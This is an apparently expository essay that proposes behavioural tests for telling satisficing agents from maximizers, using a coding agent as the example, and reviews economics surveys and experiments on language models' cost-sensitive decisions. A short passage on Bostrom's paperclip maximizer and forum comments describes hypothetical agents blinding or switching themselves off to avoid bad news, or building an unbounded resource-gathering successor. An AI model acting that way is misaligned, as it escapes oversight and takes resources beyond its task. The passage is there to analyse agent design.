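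The refusal is more informative if we know what the agent paid before. An agent that paid $15 to go from 80% to 95% was willing to pay at least $1 per point, so its rate has fallen by a factor of more than 400. The formula pV − kc keeps the rate constant, so even a refusal at $3 would have contradicted it. Refusing to pay one cent also rules out a rate that tapers off above 95%, unless it does so extremely fast.

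Some agents, including language models, may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so we have to repeat the offer. Suppose the agent refuses 60 times out of 60. If it accepts at a rate r, the chance of 60 refusals in a row is (1 − r)^60. This is 5% when r is about 4.9%, so that is the 95% upper bound on its acceptance rate. To bring the bound down to 1%, we would need 299 refusals in a row. The bound applies only to the offer we repeated, and it assumes that the responses are independent and the acceptance rate is constant.

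A few acceptances wouldn't disprove a zero willingness to pay either, because an agent that misreads one offer in fifty will occasionally accept one it would otherwise refuse. We can check for this by including offers that charge a cent for no improvement. If the agent accepts those as often as offers that do bring an improvement, its other purchases are probably mistakes too.

### Taking away the price

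A maximizer that places little value on success may refuse to pay even the smallest price we can set, so a free improvement is a better test. Suppose we offer the agent a plan with a 99% chance of success in place of one with a 95% chance, at the same cost and with no other drawback. A maximizer that values success at all will always take it, while a satisficer whose threshold both plans meet has no reason to prefer either.

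That doesn't mean the satisficer will refuse. In the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one reader complained that a satisficing agent isn't well defined, because nobody had specified what it does when it has two ways of meeting its goal. Another replied that maximizers have the same problem, but a maximizer rarely faces an exact tie, as a third pointed out, whereas any two acceptable options tie for a satisficer.

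We can learn how an agent breaks these ties by changing the order in which it sees the plans:

| Agent | Choice if the 95% plan comes first | Choice if the 99% plan comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 99% | 99% |
| Satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan | 95% | 99% |
| Satisficer that picks an acceptable plan at random | Either | Either |
| Satisficer that breaks ties by chance of success | 99% | 99% |

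If an agent knowingly leaves a free improvement, it isn't a maximizer that values the gain. If it takes the improvement, it could be any of the four, including the satisficer in the last row, which always takes the better of two free plans. We therefore also need the one-cent offer. That satisficer won't pay a cent for the same four points, and if it earlier paid $15 to reach 95%, we can't explain the refusal by saying that it hardly values success.

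The test also needs two options that reach the threshold. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) considers a case, for programs that learn by trial and error, in which the aspiration level is set so that satisficing amounts to optimizing. In that case, the agent never has a better option to turn down.

### Turning down the better option for nothing

Philosophers disagree about whether it can be reasonable to refuse a free improvement. Michael Slote thinks it can. He gives the example of an office worker who isn't hungry in the middle of the afternoon but would enjoy a free snack from the fridge by the desk. The worker doesn't take one because they feel no need for it, not because they are dieting or busy. Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, describes Slote's position as the radical view that it can be rational to choose a worse option gratuitously, without any reason that favours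 it.

Ben Bradley's objection is about preventing a benefit instead of declining one. Suppose morality requires an outcome worth at least 95, and an outcome worth 99 will come about if a person does nothing. A simple threshold permits the person to step in and reduce it to 95. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be cancelling a free test run that was about to raise the chance of success from 95% to 99%. The user would lose four percentage points and nobody would gain anything. The office worker in Slote's example loses only their own snack, so the example is a poor guide to cases in which someone else bears the loss.

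Chappell agrees with Bradley that this result is absurd. He limits the burden people must take on, not the outcome they must achieve. They must do the best they can within that limit, and the best they can with any greater burden they choose to take on.

Suppose the limit is 10 units of effort, and a person has four options:

| Option | Effort | People helped | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | No, because B helps more people within the limit |
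| B | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 30 | 4 | No, because D helps more people for the same effort |
| D | 30 | 5 | Yes |

Nobody may turn down a free improvement under this rule, since a better outcome that takes no extra effort is always within reach.

Malicious people pose a problem for the rule, because someone who badly wants to spoil things for others might need more effort to hold back than the limit allows. Chappell answers that the limit is the effort this particular person would need to show adequate concern for others. Malice is incompatible with adequate concern, so the limit is high enough to cover holding back. He accepts that there may be rare exceptions, where an innocent impulse is very hard to resist and acting on it would do very little harm. Giving in would then spare the person a real burden, so it wouldn't be gratuitous.

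An agent that followed Chappell's rule would take every free improvement, just as a maximizer does. Refusing one can therefore show that an agent is the kind of satisficer Slote defends, but an agent that accepts one could still be the kind Chappell defends.

### Costs hidden in a free offer

Chappell measures burdens by willpower instead of money, partly because giving the same amount can take different amounts of willpower. Suppose someone sets up a large donation to charity while sleepwalking and discovers it on waking. Letting the payment go through costs as much as deciding to make it would have, but takes much less effort. Similarly, an offer to a coding agent can cost no money and still require the agent to read it, compare it with the current plan and switch.

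*Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats any decision as a process of eliminating options, which generally uses more resources the further it goes. An agent with limited resources may have to stop while several options remain, even if it would prefer the best one.

Suppose reading an offer costs the maximizer with V = 100 and k = 1 the equivalent of 50 cents, and switching plans costs it $1. If it knows these costs, it will ignore a free improvement from 98% to 99%, which is worth only $1 to it, but take one from 95% to 99%, which is worth $4. It may also ignore a good offer because it doesn't know in advance which offers are good. If only one in twenty contains a four-point improvement and the rest are useless, reading an offer brings an average benefit of 15 cents after the cost of switching. That is less than the 50 cents it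 costs to read one, so the maximizer does best to leave them all unread.

Repeating a choice can add to its burden. Chappell discusses a person who could do more good by giving up marathon training and putting the same effort into helping others. Doing this once may be no harder than training, but never pursuing anything for its own sake could be exhausting over a lifetime. He considers this a promising but not decisive reply to what he sees as the most serious objection to his view. A coding agent might similarly pass up one improvement that takes no extra effort if taking it meant having to look for another on every bug.

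To measure the cost of switching, we can give the agent a plan and offer a small refund if it changes to another plan with the same chance of success. If it changes for 30 cents but not for 20, its switching cost is between 20 and 30 cents. This works only if the agent likes to save money. We can also compare two free offers to raise the chance of success by four points, one from 94% to 98% and the other from 95% to 99%. If the offers use the same wording and require the same steps, their hidden costs should be equal. The maximizer takes both or neither. The satisficer takes the first because 94% is below its threshold, but has no reason to take the second.

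Even this comparison can mislead us about an agent with a kink. If the agent values each point at $5 up to 95% and $1 after that, the first offer is worth $8 to it and the second $4. With a hidden cost of $6, it would take the first and decline the second, as a satisficer would. It is therefore better to remove hidden costs where we can. We can prepare both plans in advance, describe them at equal length, and require the agent to choose one, with no default. If we also vary which comes first, a maximizer that has read both will choose the 99% plan every time.

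We can also rule out inertia by reversing the offer. We give the agent the 99% plan and offer it one cent to accept the 95% plan instead. A satisficer that takes the cheapest acceptable plan will switch. Inertia can't explain the switch, because it requires an action, so it shows that the four percentage points are worth less than a cent to the agent.

### A good enough result and a sure enough result

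An agent can be indifferent to a better result and still spend resources to become more certain of the result it has. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI with a fixed target of a million paperclips. It has a step utility function, so extra paperclips are worth nothing to it, but it keeps recounting because it can never be certain that it has made the first million.

Suppose success is worth 100, and the machine assigns a 1% probability to having made too few paperclips. A recount detects a shortage 90% of the time, and the machine can then make the missing paperclips. The first recount therefore raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, so it is worth 0.9. If it finds no shortage, the probability of one falls to about 0.1%, so a second recount is worth about 0.09, and a third about 0.009. The value never reaches zero, so the machine never stops if recounting costs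 nothing, but it stops after two recounts if each costs 0.05.

A count raises the expected chance of success only if the machine can act on what it finds. Otherwise the count may make the machine more or less confident, but on average the chance of success stays the same. If the task is to have a million paperclips by midnight, a recount at one in the morning can't help because it is too late to make up a shortfall.

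Bostrom allows that the machine might stop if its motivation system were "of a special kind", or if its goal also penalized plans with excessively wide effects on the world. Such a penalty would make it a cost-sensitive maximizer. The special kind of motivation could be a probability threshold. With a threshold of 99%, the machine in the example wouldn't recount at all, and with one of 99.95%, it would recount twice and stop. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 12*, a reader similarly suggested letting the machine settle for 89% to 95% certainty and limiting its computing, energy and space. The reader added that Bostrom had considered very similar proposals and still thought such a machine would be extremely difficult to constrain.

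A probability threshold can also go wrong if the agent must *stay* above it. The comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* discuss an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the required level. Armstrong objected that once such an agent reached the level, it would blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news could lower its estimate. Another commenter worried that an agent might reach its level by building a second machine that gathers resources without limit, and that this machine could carry on after the first had stopped.

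Two offers distinguish a step utility from a probability threshold. In both, the user counts a repair as a success if it passes at least 95 of 100 tests. The first offer replaces a repair that is certain to pass 96 tests with one that is certain to pass all 100. The second raises the chance of success from 96% to 99%, where a successful repair passes 96 tests and a failed one passes 86. The table gives the most that each of three agents would pay for each offer.

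| Agent | 96 tests to 100, both certain | 96% chance of success to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer that values each test at $1 | $4 | $0.30 |
| Maximizer with a step utility, V = 100 and k = 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Satisficer that wants a 95% chance of at least 95 tests | $0 | $0 |

The results in the first offer have to be certain. If the agent only expects its repair to pass 96 tests, a repair that it expects to pass 100 gives it a margin for error, and the agent with the step utility will pay for that margin.

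The second offer has to start above the satisficer's threshold. A satisficer that wanted a 97% chance would accept an increase from 96% to 99%, and we could mistake it for the maximizer with the step utility. We can repeat the offer from 99%, then from 99.9%, and see whether the agent stops accepting free increases in certainty. If it still accepts them at the highest chance we can credibly offer, it may have a step utility, or its threshold may be above that chance.

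## Whether the rate rises with the stakes

The offers so far varied the chance of success but not the value of success. We can also repeat a single offer and raise that value. A maximizer's rate is V/k, so if V doubles, it will accept twice the cost for the same improvement. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level and a fixed budget has no reason to accept a higher cost.

### Doubling the stakes

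The maximizer with V = 100 and k = 1 will pay up to $15 to go from 80% to 95%, and so will the satisficer that wants a 95% chance and has a $15 budget. If V rises to 200, each percentage point is worth $2 to the maximizer instead of $1, so its limit rises to $30, while the satisficer's limit stays at $15. Both agents would refuse to pay $20 when V is 100, but the maximizer would accept that price when V is 200 and the satisficer would still refuse.

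This works only if V alone changes. A user with a more serious bug may also be in more of a hurry. If V doubles and each hour of delay also hurts twice as much, then k doubles too, and the maximizer will wait no longer for test results than before.

### More users, but how much more utility?

We can't set V directly. We can tell the agent that 4,000 people rely on the software instead of 1,000, but V depends on how much the agent cares about the extra 3,000.

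The table shows the most that four agents would pay to go from 80% to 95%. Three are maximizers with k = 1, and V is 100 for each of them at 1,000 users. They differ in how V grows: in proportion to the number of users, with its square root, or towards a ceiling of 110. (In the last case, V = 110n/(n + 100), where n is the number of users.)

| Users | V proportional to users | V grows with the square root | V near its ceiling | Satisficer with fixed aspirations |
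|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $15 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| 2,000 | $30 | $21.21 | $15.71 | $15 |
| 4,000 | $60 | $30 | $16.10 | $15 |
| 16,000 | $240 | $60 | $16.40 | $15 |

With square-root utility, quadrupling the number of users only doubles the limit. The maximizer near its ceiling pays only $1.40 more when the number of users rises sixteenfold. If our prices rose in $5 steps, it would accept $15 and refuse $20 every time, like the satisficer. A flat response therefore doesn't prove satisficing. A designer might even build in a ceiling on V, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed.

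The value language models place on money may rise much more slowly than the amount. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. For the nine post-trained models, the ratings grew roughly as the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, where 0.5 would be a square root. If a maximizer's utility followed the same curves, doubling the prize would raise its limit from $15 to between $15.10 and $19.39. But these are ratings of feelings, and a model's choices might follow a different curve.

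The penalty for spending can be curved too. Suppose V is proportional to the number of users, but spending c dollars lowers the agent's utility by c²/15, so each extra dollar lowers it more than the last. This maximizer pays $15, $21.21, $30 and $60, the same as the one with square-root utility. We can't tell from its answers alone whether it cares less about each extra user or more about each extra dollar.

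### Satisficers whose standards rise

A rising response doesn't prove maximizing either. A satisficer might set its budget at 1.5 cents per user and still take the first plan that offers a 95% chance of success within that budget. It would pay up to $15 for 1,000 users, $30 for 2,000 and $240 for 16,000, the same limits as the maximizer whose V is proportional to users.

A satisficer might instead demand a better chance of success when more is at stake. It could accept 95% for a hobby project but insist on 99% for a payroll system. If its budget is $15 in both cases, it will pay up to $15 to go from 80% to 95% on the hobby project but nothing for the same improvement on the payroll system, where 95% isn't good enough. A maximizer's willingness to pay for that improvement can't fall if V has gone up and the cost matters no more than before.

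### Scaling the prize and the cost together

A companion test multiplies the prize and the price by the same factor. Suppose a working repair earns a $100 bonus, and the maximizer values every dollar equally, whether it earns or spends it. If we multiply both the bonus and the price by s, the score of each option becomes

p × sV − k × sc = s(pV − kc).

Every score is s times what it was, so the options keep the same ranking. This maximizer pays $12 to raise its chance of success from 80% to 95% when the bonus is $100, and $120 when the bonus is $1,000. It refuses to pay $18 for the same improvement when the bonus is $100, or $1.80 when the bonus is $10.

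The satisficer with a $15 budget reverses its choice in both cases. It pays $12 but not $120, and it refuses to pay $18 but pays $1.80.

Curved utility can make a maximizer do the same. If its utility grows with the square root of the bonus, a $400 bonus makes the improvement worth 30 instead of 15, while the price has gone from $12 to $48. It refuses, and we might think it had reached a spending cap. To check, we can start from several prices and scale each one up, along with the bonus, until the agent stops buying:

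| Price when the bonus is $100 | Square-root maximizer stops above | Satisficer stops above |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | $18.75 | $15 |
| $10 | $22.50 | $15 |
| $5 | $45 | $15 |

The satisficer always stops at its cap, whereas the maximizer accepts a higher price when the original price was a better bargain, because the bonus has grown more by the time the price gets high.

Unchanged choices also don't show that utility is linear. If the gain from the bonus and the loss from spending both grow with the square root of the amount, quadrupling the bonus and the price doubles both the gain and the loss, so the maximizer chooses as before. A satisficer that budgets 15% of the bonus also chooses as before.

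According to the summary of human experiments in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), people become more averse to risk as real payoffs grow, as they would under some forms of curved utility, but their contributions to a shared fund change little. Multiplying all the payoffs in the same study's games by a common factor changed how often five language models cooperated, frequently in opposite directions. Much of the change came from making small payoffs even smaller, where no person would notice a meaningful difference. Neither a steadily curved utility function nor a spending cap obviously explains this, and the models may have been reacting to the numerals.

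### A hundred times as many birds

An agent can also give a flat response because the size of the stakes never registered. The best-known examples come from surveys of people.

After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Exxon expected a damages claim that would rely on contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon funded a test of the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked 1,205 people in two Georgia shopping malls how much they would pay to put wire nets over ponds of waste oil, where migrating waterfowl were landing and dying. Each person read one of three versions, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

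| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment | Average per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

These figures leave out 29% of the responses, mainly because people gave no number, rejected the premise of the question, or named an extreme amount. The researchers found no significant difference between the three sets of answers. When they compared the averages using statistical models, four of the six comparisons showed no significant difference and the other two were borderline. They calculated that they would have needed samples at least twice as large for the small differences in their preferred model to be significant. The survey could therefore have missed a modest rise, but not one close to proportional to the number of birds.

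Someone looking for satisficers might conclude that people had set aside about $25 for birds and didn't care how many it saved. But Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch attributed results of this kind to people buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which doesn't depend much on the size of the cause.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blamed poor surveys more than the people who answered them. He pointed out that the three versions also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who focused on the percentages would have seen three small numbers instead of a hundredfold increase. Desvousges and colleagues had also analysed their data after removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers. From those trimmed figures, Carson estimated that people would pay about $47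 plus $8.50 for each percent of the population saved. By that estimate, the largest programme is worth about a third more than one that saves almost no birds.

Desvousges and colleagues had warned that removing extreme answers can bias an average. Carson acknowledged that even the trimmed payments didn't rise at every step. He conceded that anyone who accepts evidence from a quick shopping-mall survey should probably count the study as support for insensitivity.

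David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. The average payments for the three numbers of birds, from smallest to largest, were $84, $62 and $122. Carson found that without the two largest answers, the averages rose steadily, from $54 to $62 to $88. In his analysis of the full data, the typical payment roughly doubled between 2,000 and 200,000 birds. So these people probably did respond to the number, though only slightly. Carson also argued that economic theory doesn't specify how much payments should rise with the number of birds. Without a further assumption, the theory even allows a person's utility to be flat once they have some of a good, as the maximizer's is near its ceiling.

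In a companion survey about oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues found that people offered an average of $144 to reduce the harm from small spills, but only $95 to reduce the harm from all spills, large and small. Carson noted that the questionnaire gave a lower probability of preventing a large spill, so the stakes and the chance of success had changed together. We could make the same mistake with a coding agent by moving the bug from a hobby project to a hospital's records system, because the agent may think the hospital's bug is harder to fix and expect the same tests to help less.

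In a foreword to the 2010 edition, Kevin Boyle, who worked on both surveys, observed that each person had seen only one level of harm, whereas shoppers can usually compare the alternatives. He cited a study in which people responded more to the size of a benefit when they could see different levels together.

We can run two tests on a coding agent. First, we describe one bug that affects 1,000 users and another that affects 16,000, and ask which it would fix first if it had the same chance of fixing either. If it always picks the bug that affects more users, it can use that number to compare bugs side by side. Then we offer the tradeoff for each bug in a separate session, and ask at the end of each how many users the bug affects. If the agent answers correctly but gives up the same amount for a given increase in its chance of success, it probably hasn't misread the stakes, though it may still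 have ignored them when deciding how much to give up.

### Several improvements at several stakes

We can learn more by offering several improvements at each level of stakes. The table shows the most each of five agents would give up for each improvement, first with 1,000 users at stake and then with 4,000. Each improvement is offered separately.

| Agent | 80% to 90% | 80% to 95% | 95% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
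| Maximizer, V proportional to users | $10, then $40 | $15, then $60 | $4, then $16 |
| Maximizer, V grows with the square root | $10, then $20 | $15, then $30 | $4, then $8 |
| Satisficer with fixed aspirations | $0, then $0 | $15, then $15 | $0, then $0 |
| Satisficer that raises its budget | $0, then $0 | $15, then $60 | $0, then $0 |
| Satisficer that raises its level to 99% | $0, then $0 | $15, then $0 | $0, then $15 |

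Both maximizers' payments stay in the ratio 10 to 15 to 4. At any given stakes, V is a single number that multiplies the value of every improvement, so it cancels when we divide one payment by another. This holds however sharply utility curves with the number of users. If the cost is curved, the ratios can change, but the maximizer still won't pay less for a larger improvement than for a smaller one.

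A satisficer could not easily produce this pattern. To spend resources on both the move from 80% to 90% and the move from 95% to 99% at the same stakes, it would need an aspiration level that was no higher than 90% and also above 95%. Adjusting its budget or aspiration level as the stakes rise doesn't help, because these requirements conflict whatever the stakes are.

In the last row, when more people depend on the repair, the agent stops spending resources to raise the chance of success from 80% to 95% and starts spending them to raise it from 95% to 99%. This would be equally hard to explain if the agent were a maximizer, because increasing V can't make an improvement worth less to a maximizer.

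An agent that pays $10, $15 and $4 regardless of the number of users is not behaving like any of the three satisficers. It may be a maximizer whose V is near its ceiling, or one that ignores the number of users.

Even a clear pattern covers only the stakes we have tried. Suppose one maximizer's V keeps growing in proportion to the number of users, while another's grows the same way up to 20,000 users and then stays constant. They give identical answers at every level up to 16,000 users. With ten million users, the first would pay up to $150,000 to go from 80% to 95%, and the second would pay at most $300.

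Telling an agent that ten million people depend on its repair may not show whether its rate rises with the stakes, because the agent may not believe us. If the agent whose V keeps growing thinks there is a 1% chance that the claim is true and a 99% chance that the real number is 1,000, it will pay at most about $1,515. Its limit would be almost a hundred times higher if it were sure the claim was true.

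## What experiments on language models show

We made up the coding agent's preferences in these examples, but we have to infer a language model's. Researchers have usually varied only one thing at a time, such as the model's confidence, the penalty for a mistake or what the model gives up to check.

### Nine coding contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is the study that comes closest to recovering a model's decision rule. The researchers had language models act as software contractors and offered each model nine contracts, one at a time. Each contract was a short Python task that earned the model $1 if its code passed every test and cost it $1 if the code failed any. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result before receiving the next offer.

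The tasks came from a standard collection of 1,140. The researchers used 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so they knew in advance which contracts would pay. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and received a slightly altered set of tasks. Nine contracts, each solvable or not, can form 2^9 = 512 sequences, and each model worked through all of them. Half the contracts were solvable, so a model would break even on average whether it accepted every contract or declined every contract.

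All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after several failures. Some still learned to turn work down. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, although its stated confidence had fallen much less.

Barkan and colleagues then grouped each model's decisions by its profit at the time and, for each level of profit, found the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds matched nearly all the decisions. They used the thresholds to derive a utility function for each model, and every function rose with profit and showed risk aversion. They concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their confidence, meaning consistent with maximizing expected utility.

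The match with a threshold is good evidence that stated confidence guides decisions for models that often declined, but weaker evidence for a model that accepted nearly everything. If a model accepted 95% of contracts at random, a threshold of 0% would still match 95% of its decisions.

### Why the utility functions had to rise

Let u(w) be the utility of a profit of w dollars, and let p be the model's threshold at that profit. A maximizer whose confidence is exactly at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

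p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Barkan and colleagues used this equation to work out each utility from the ones before it. We can rearrange it to give

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

The utility of each extra dollar is therefore the utility of the previous dollar multiplied by (1 − p)/p, which is positive for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 100%. The researchers set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, as the theory allows, so the first dollar has positive utility and every later dollar must too. Because even randomly chosen thresholds in that range would produce a rising utility function, the rise does not test whether the models were maximizing.

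The aversion to risk adds no independent evidence either. Suppose a model's threshold is always 70%. Each dollar is then worth 3/7 as much as the one before, so profits of $1, $2 and $3 have utilities of 1, 1.43 and 1.61, and utility levels off at 1.75. It flattens only because the threshold is above 50%. If we estimate the slope and curvature from neighbouring points, the standard measure of risk aversion for a threshold p is 4p − 2, which depends only on the threshold.

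A satisficer that follows the rule "accept when at least 70% sure" would make the same choices. Most of the models had roughly constant risk aversion unless they were more than $2 in debt, and a constant threshold would produce this pattern.

The models were less risk-averse when they were deeper in debt, accepting contracts at lower confidence. Barkan and colleagues suggest that a weak form of prospect theory, in which people take more risks after losses, could explain this. But a satisficer that lowered its aspiration level after disappointments, like Simon's house seller, would do the same. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a model that is $3 in debt has also seen at least three of its own failures.

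The instructions make the thresholds still harder to interpret. The models were told to maximize profit and also to decline any contract they weren't confident about. A model trying only to maximize average profit would accept any contract above 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, as we would expect if they were following the second instruction. The models may also have learned to distrust their own estimates, in which case a stated 70% might correspond to a real belief of 50%.

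### The same contracts with different payoffs

We could separate the two readings by changing what a contract pays. The maximizer with the utility function above gains 1.61 if it earns $3 and loses 2.33 if it loses $1. When a contract offers $3 for success and takes $1 for failure, its threshold is therefore

2.33/(1.61 + 2.33) = 59%.

The table compares this "fitted" maximizer with the fixed rule and two other maximizers. The risk-neutral maximizer maximizes only average profit. The loss-averse one evaluates each contract separately and weights a $1 loss as heavily as a $2.33 gain.

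| Gain for success, loss for failure | Risk-neutral maximizer | Fitted maximizer | Loss-averse maximizer | Fixed 70% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| $3, $1 | 25% | 59% | 44% | 70% |
| $1, $3 | 75% | 95% | 88% | 70% |
| $3, $3 | 50% | 93% | 70% | 70% |

Raising only the gain or only the loss separates the fixed rule from all three maximizers. Raising both together doesn't separate it from the loss-averse maximizer, whose threshold stays at 70%. The most useful contracts are those where the agents disagree. If a model is 65% sure of success and stands to gain $3 or lose $1, every maximizer in the table accepts and the fixed rule declines. If it is 73% sure and stands to gain $1 or lose $3, every maximizer declines and the fixed rule accepts.

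A satisficer might instead have an aspiration level for its total profit. If it were content with $3, it would decline every contract after earning that much, however sure it was of success. Its threshold would then be 100%, so the multiplier (1 − p)/p would be zero and a fourth dollar would add no utility. Barkan and colleagues found no stretches where utility was flat in this way. But they had told the models to maximize profit, so a model that would otherwise settle for $3 had a reason to keep accepting contracts.

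### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

A later study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the payoffs, but used exam questions instead of contracts. Models could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty stated in the prompt, which ranged from 0 to 100 points.

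If the penalty is λ, a model that maximizes its expected score should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models should therefore have abstained far more often as the penalty rose, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they mostly got wrong.

As the penalty changed, the models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. On the hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models made the choice their own confidence called for between 12% and 62% of the time. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers instead applied the optimal rule to the models' stated confidence, all ten scores improved.

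This is strong evidence that these models weren't maximizing the stated score. They might have been maximizing something else, such as the score plus a bonus for giving the user an answer. But a model that is 67% sure and faces a penalty of 100 loses about 32 points on average by answering, so the bonus would have to be worth more than 32 correct answers.

The models were more likely answering out of habit and ignoring the penalty than following a fixed rule such as "answer when 70% sure." A fixed rule would also explain the lack of movement, but GPT-5 nano answered most of the questions on the hard exam even though its average confidence was only 51%. Wang and colleagues caution that a model's real confidence may differ from the number it states.

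The models that Barkan and colleagues tested as contractors could become more selective after failing and losing money, whereas the models that took exams barely did after reading about a penalty. Although the tasks and many of the models also differed, an experiment that only describes higher stakes in the prompt may therefore underestimate how much a model would respond to stakes it had experienced.

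### Holding out for a better wage

We can directly measure the point at which an agent searching for a good option stops. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models a classic search problem. An unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer each day. A worker who accepts an offer keeps that wage for good, and each day there is some chance that the worker dies and the game ends. The researchers presented each model with many different wages to find the lowest one it would accept, which is its reservation value.

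They then varied the benefit, the average offer, the spread of offers and the chance that the game ended. The table shows how much the lowest acceptable wage changed when each of these rose by one standard deviation, for the four models with the most usable results. The figures also cover two other versions of the problem, one about selling goods and one about selling financial assets.

| Model | Higher benefit | Higher average offer | Wider spread of offers | Higher chance of ending |
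|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +26.1 | +29.5 | +5.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +32.8 | +24.3 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +29.2 | +26.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Phi 4 | +11.3 | +41.7 | +0.9 | −0.4 |

The experiment changes the cost of searching by changing the benefit. A worker with a higher benefit gives up less by waiting, so an optimal searcher should hold out for more. The models did so, which means they changed their stopping point in response to cost.

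The last column is harder to reconcile with optimal search, because the models barely reacted to the daily chance of dying even though the job version told them to maximize lifetime income. Suppose offers average $200 a day with a standard deviation of $20, and the benefit is $180. A worker who maximizes lifetime income will reject offers below about $231 if the chance of dying is 1% per day, but only those below about $212 if it is 10%.

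An impatient maximizer might not react either. If a dollar tomorrow is worth half as much to the worker as a dollar today, the lowest acceptable wage falls only from about $192 to $191, because the worker cares little about the distant future. Cook and colleagues estimated this discount from the models' choices, and the averages for most models were between 0.2 and 0.8, which is extremely impatient by human standards. But the estimates varied a lot for the same model, and they changed when the researchers presented the problem as a sale instead of a job search, which shouldn't affect a stable preference for money now.

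A satisficer fits the table about as well. If it wants a wage somewhat better than its benefit and the usual offer, its aspiration level will rise with both but won't depend on how long the game is likely to last. To separate it from the impatient maximizer, we could vary the chance that the game ends over a much wider range. Even a very impatient maximizer should accept a lower wage if the game is 90% likely to end tomorrow than if it is 1% likely to, but the satisficer's level should stay the same.

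### Paying to check

A coding agent usually has to run another search or test to improve its chance of success. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) varied the cost of these extra steps for Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in three tasks.

In the simplest task, one of three boxes contained a prize. The model could open a box to check it, which multiplied the prize by γ, a number between 0 and 1, or commit to a box without checking. The optimal policy is to commit once the chance that a box holds the prize is above γ. For example, if checking keeps 90% of the prize, the model should check until it is more than 90% sure of a box, but if checking keeps 40%, it should commit once it is more than 40% sure. At a single value of γ, this policy is the same as a satisficer's probability threshold, and it differs only because its threshold changes with γ.

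When the researchers told the model how likely each box was to hold the prize and let it reason before acting, it matched the optimal policy in 94% of 100 games, which shows that even a small model can adjust its stopping point to the cost. Without these probabilities, it matched in 23%. This second result is weak evidence about the model's decision rule, because the optimal policy depends on probabilities that the model didn't have.

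It did this much less reliably when it had to judge its own chances. In a quiz with 1,000 factual questions, the model could look up information before answering, but doing so multiplied its reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Looking things up led to a correct answer about 58% of the time, so the model should have looked up anything it was less than 35% sure of at a factor of 0.6, and only what it was less than 12% sure of at 0.2. Without time to reason, it looked up 98% of the questions, whatever the factor. With reasoning, it looked up 61%, but the factor still had only a weak effect. When the researchers also gave it a corrected estimate of its chance of answering unaided, it looked up many more questions when the factor was high and fewer when it was low.

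In the last task, the model had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or guess the format and run its code. Both actions reduced the reward, and the researchers varied how much a run took away relative to a test. If a test took away 20% of the reward, a run took away between 11% and 59%. The model always began with a test, even when a run would have taken away less.

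Ding and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. The reward was net of costs, so the training favoured agents that weighed costs correctly. The model's average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.259, but it still tested first every time. The training had produced something closer to a fixed habit than to the cost-sensitive maximizer that its objective alone would suggest. Once the model also received estimates of the likely format, its first move depended on the relative costs.

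When an agent doesn't respond to a change in price, these results suggest stating its chances of success outright and repeating the offer. If it then responds, it was probably weighing costs with poor estimates of those chances. A satisficer with a fixed level and budget would still ignore any price within its budget.

### Agents that carry on, or can't decline

Three other recent studies deal with spending by AI agents, but none of them tested whether a higher price makes an agent stop sooner.

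In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict how much more of a budget they would need to finish a task. The models first did each task with no budget limit, so the size of the budget couldn't affect when they stopped. The researchers then replayed the record and asked for a prediction at each step. The predictions help explain why agents overspend. On runs that would eventually fail, the models usually predicted success even after using 60% of the budget, and they seldom predicted failure until the last 20%. Stopping whenever they predicted failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (the units of text that models process) on failed runs, and would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

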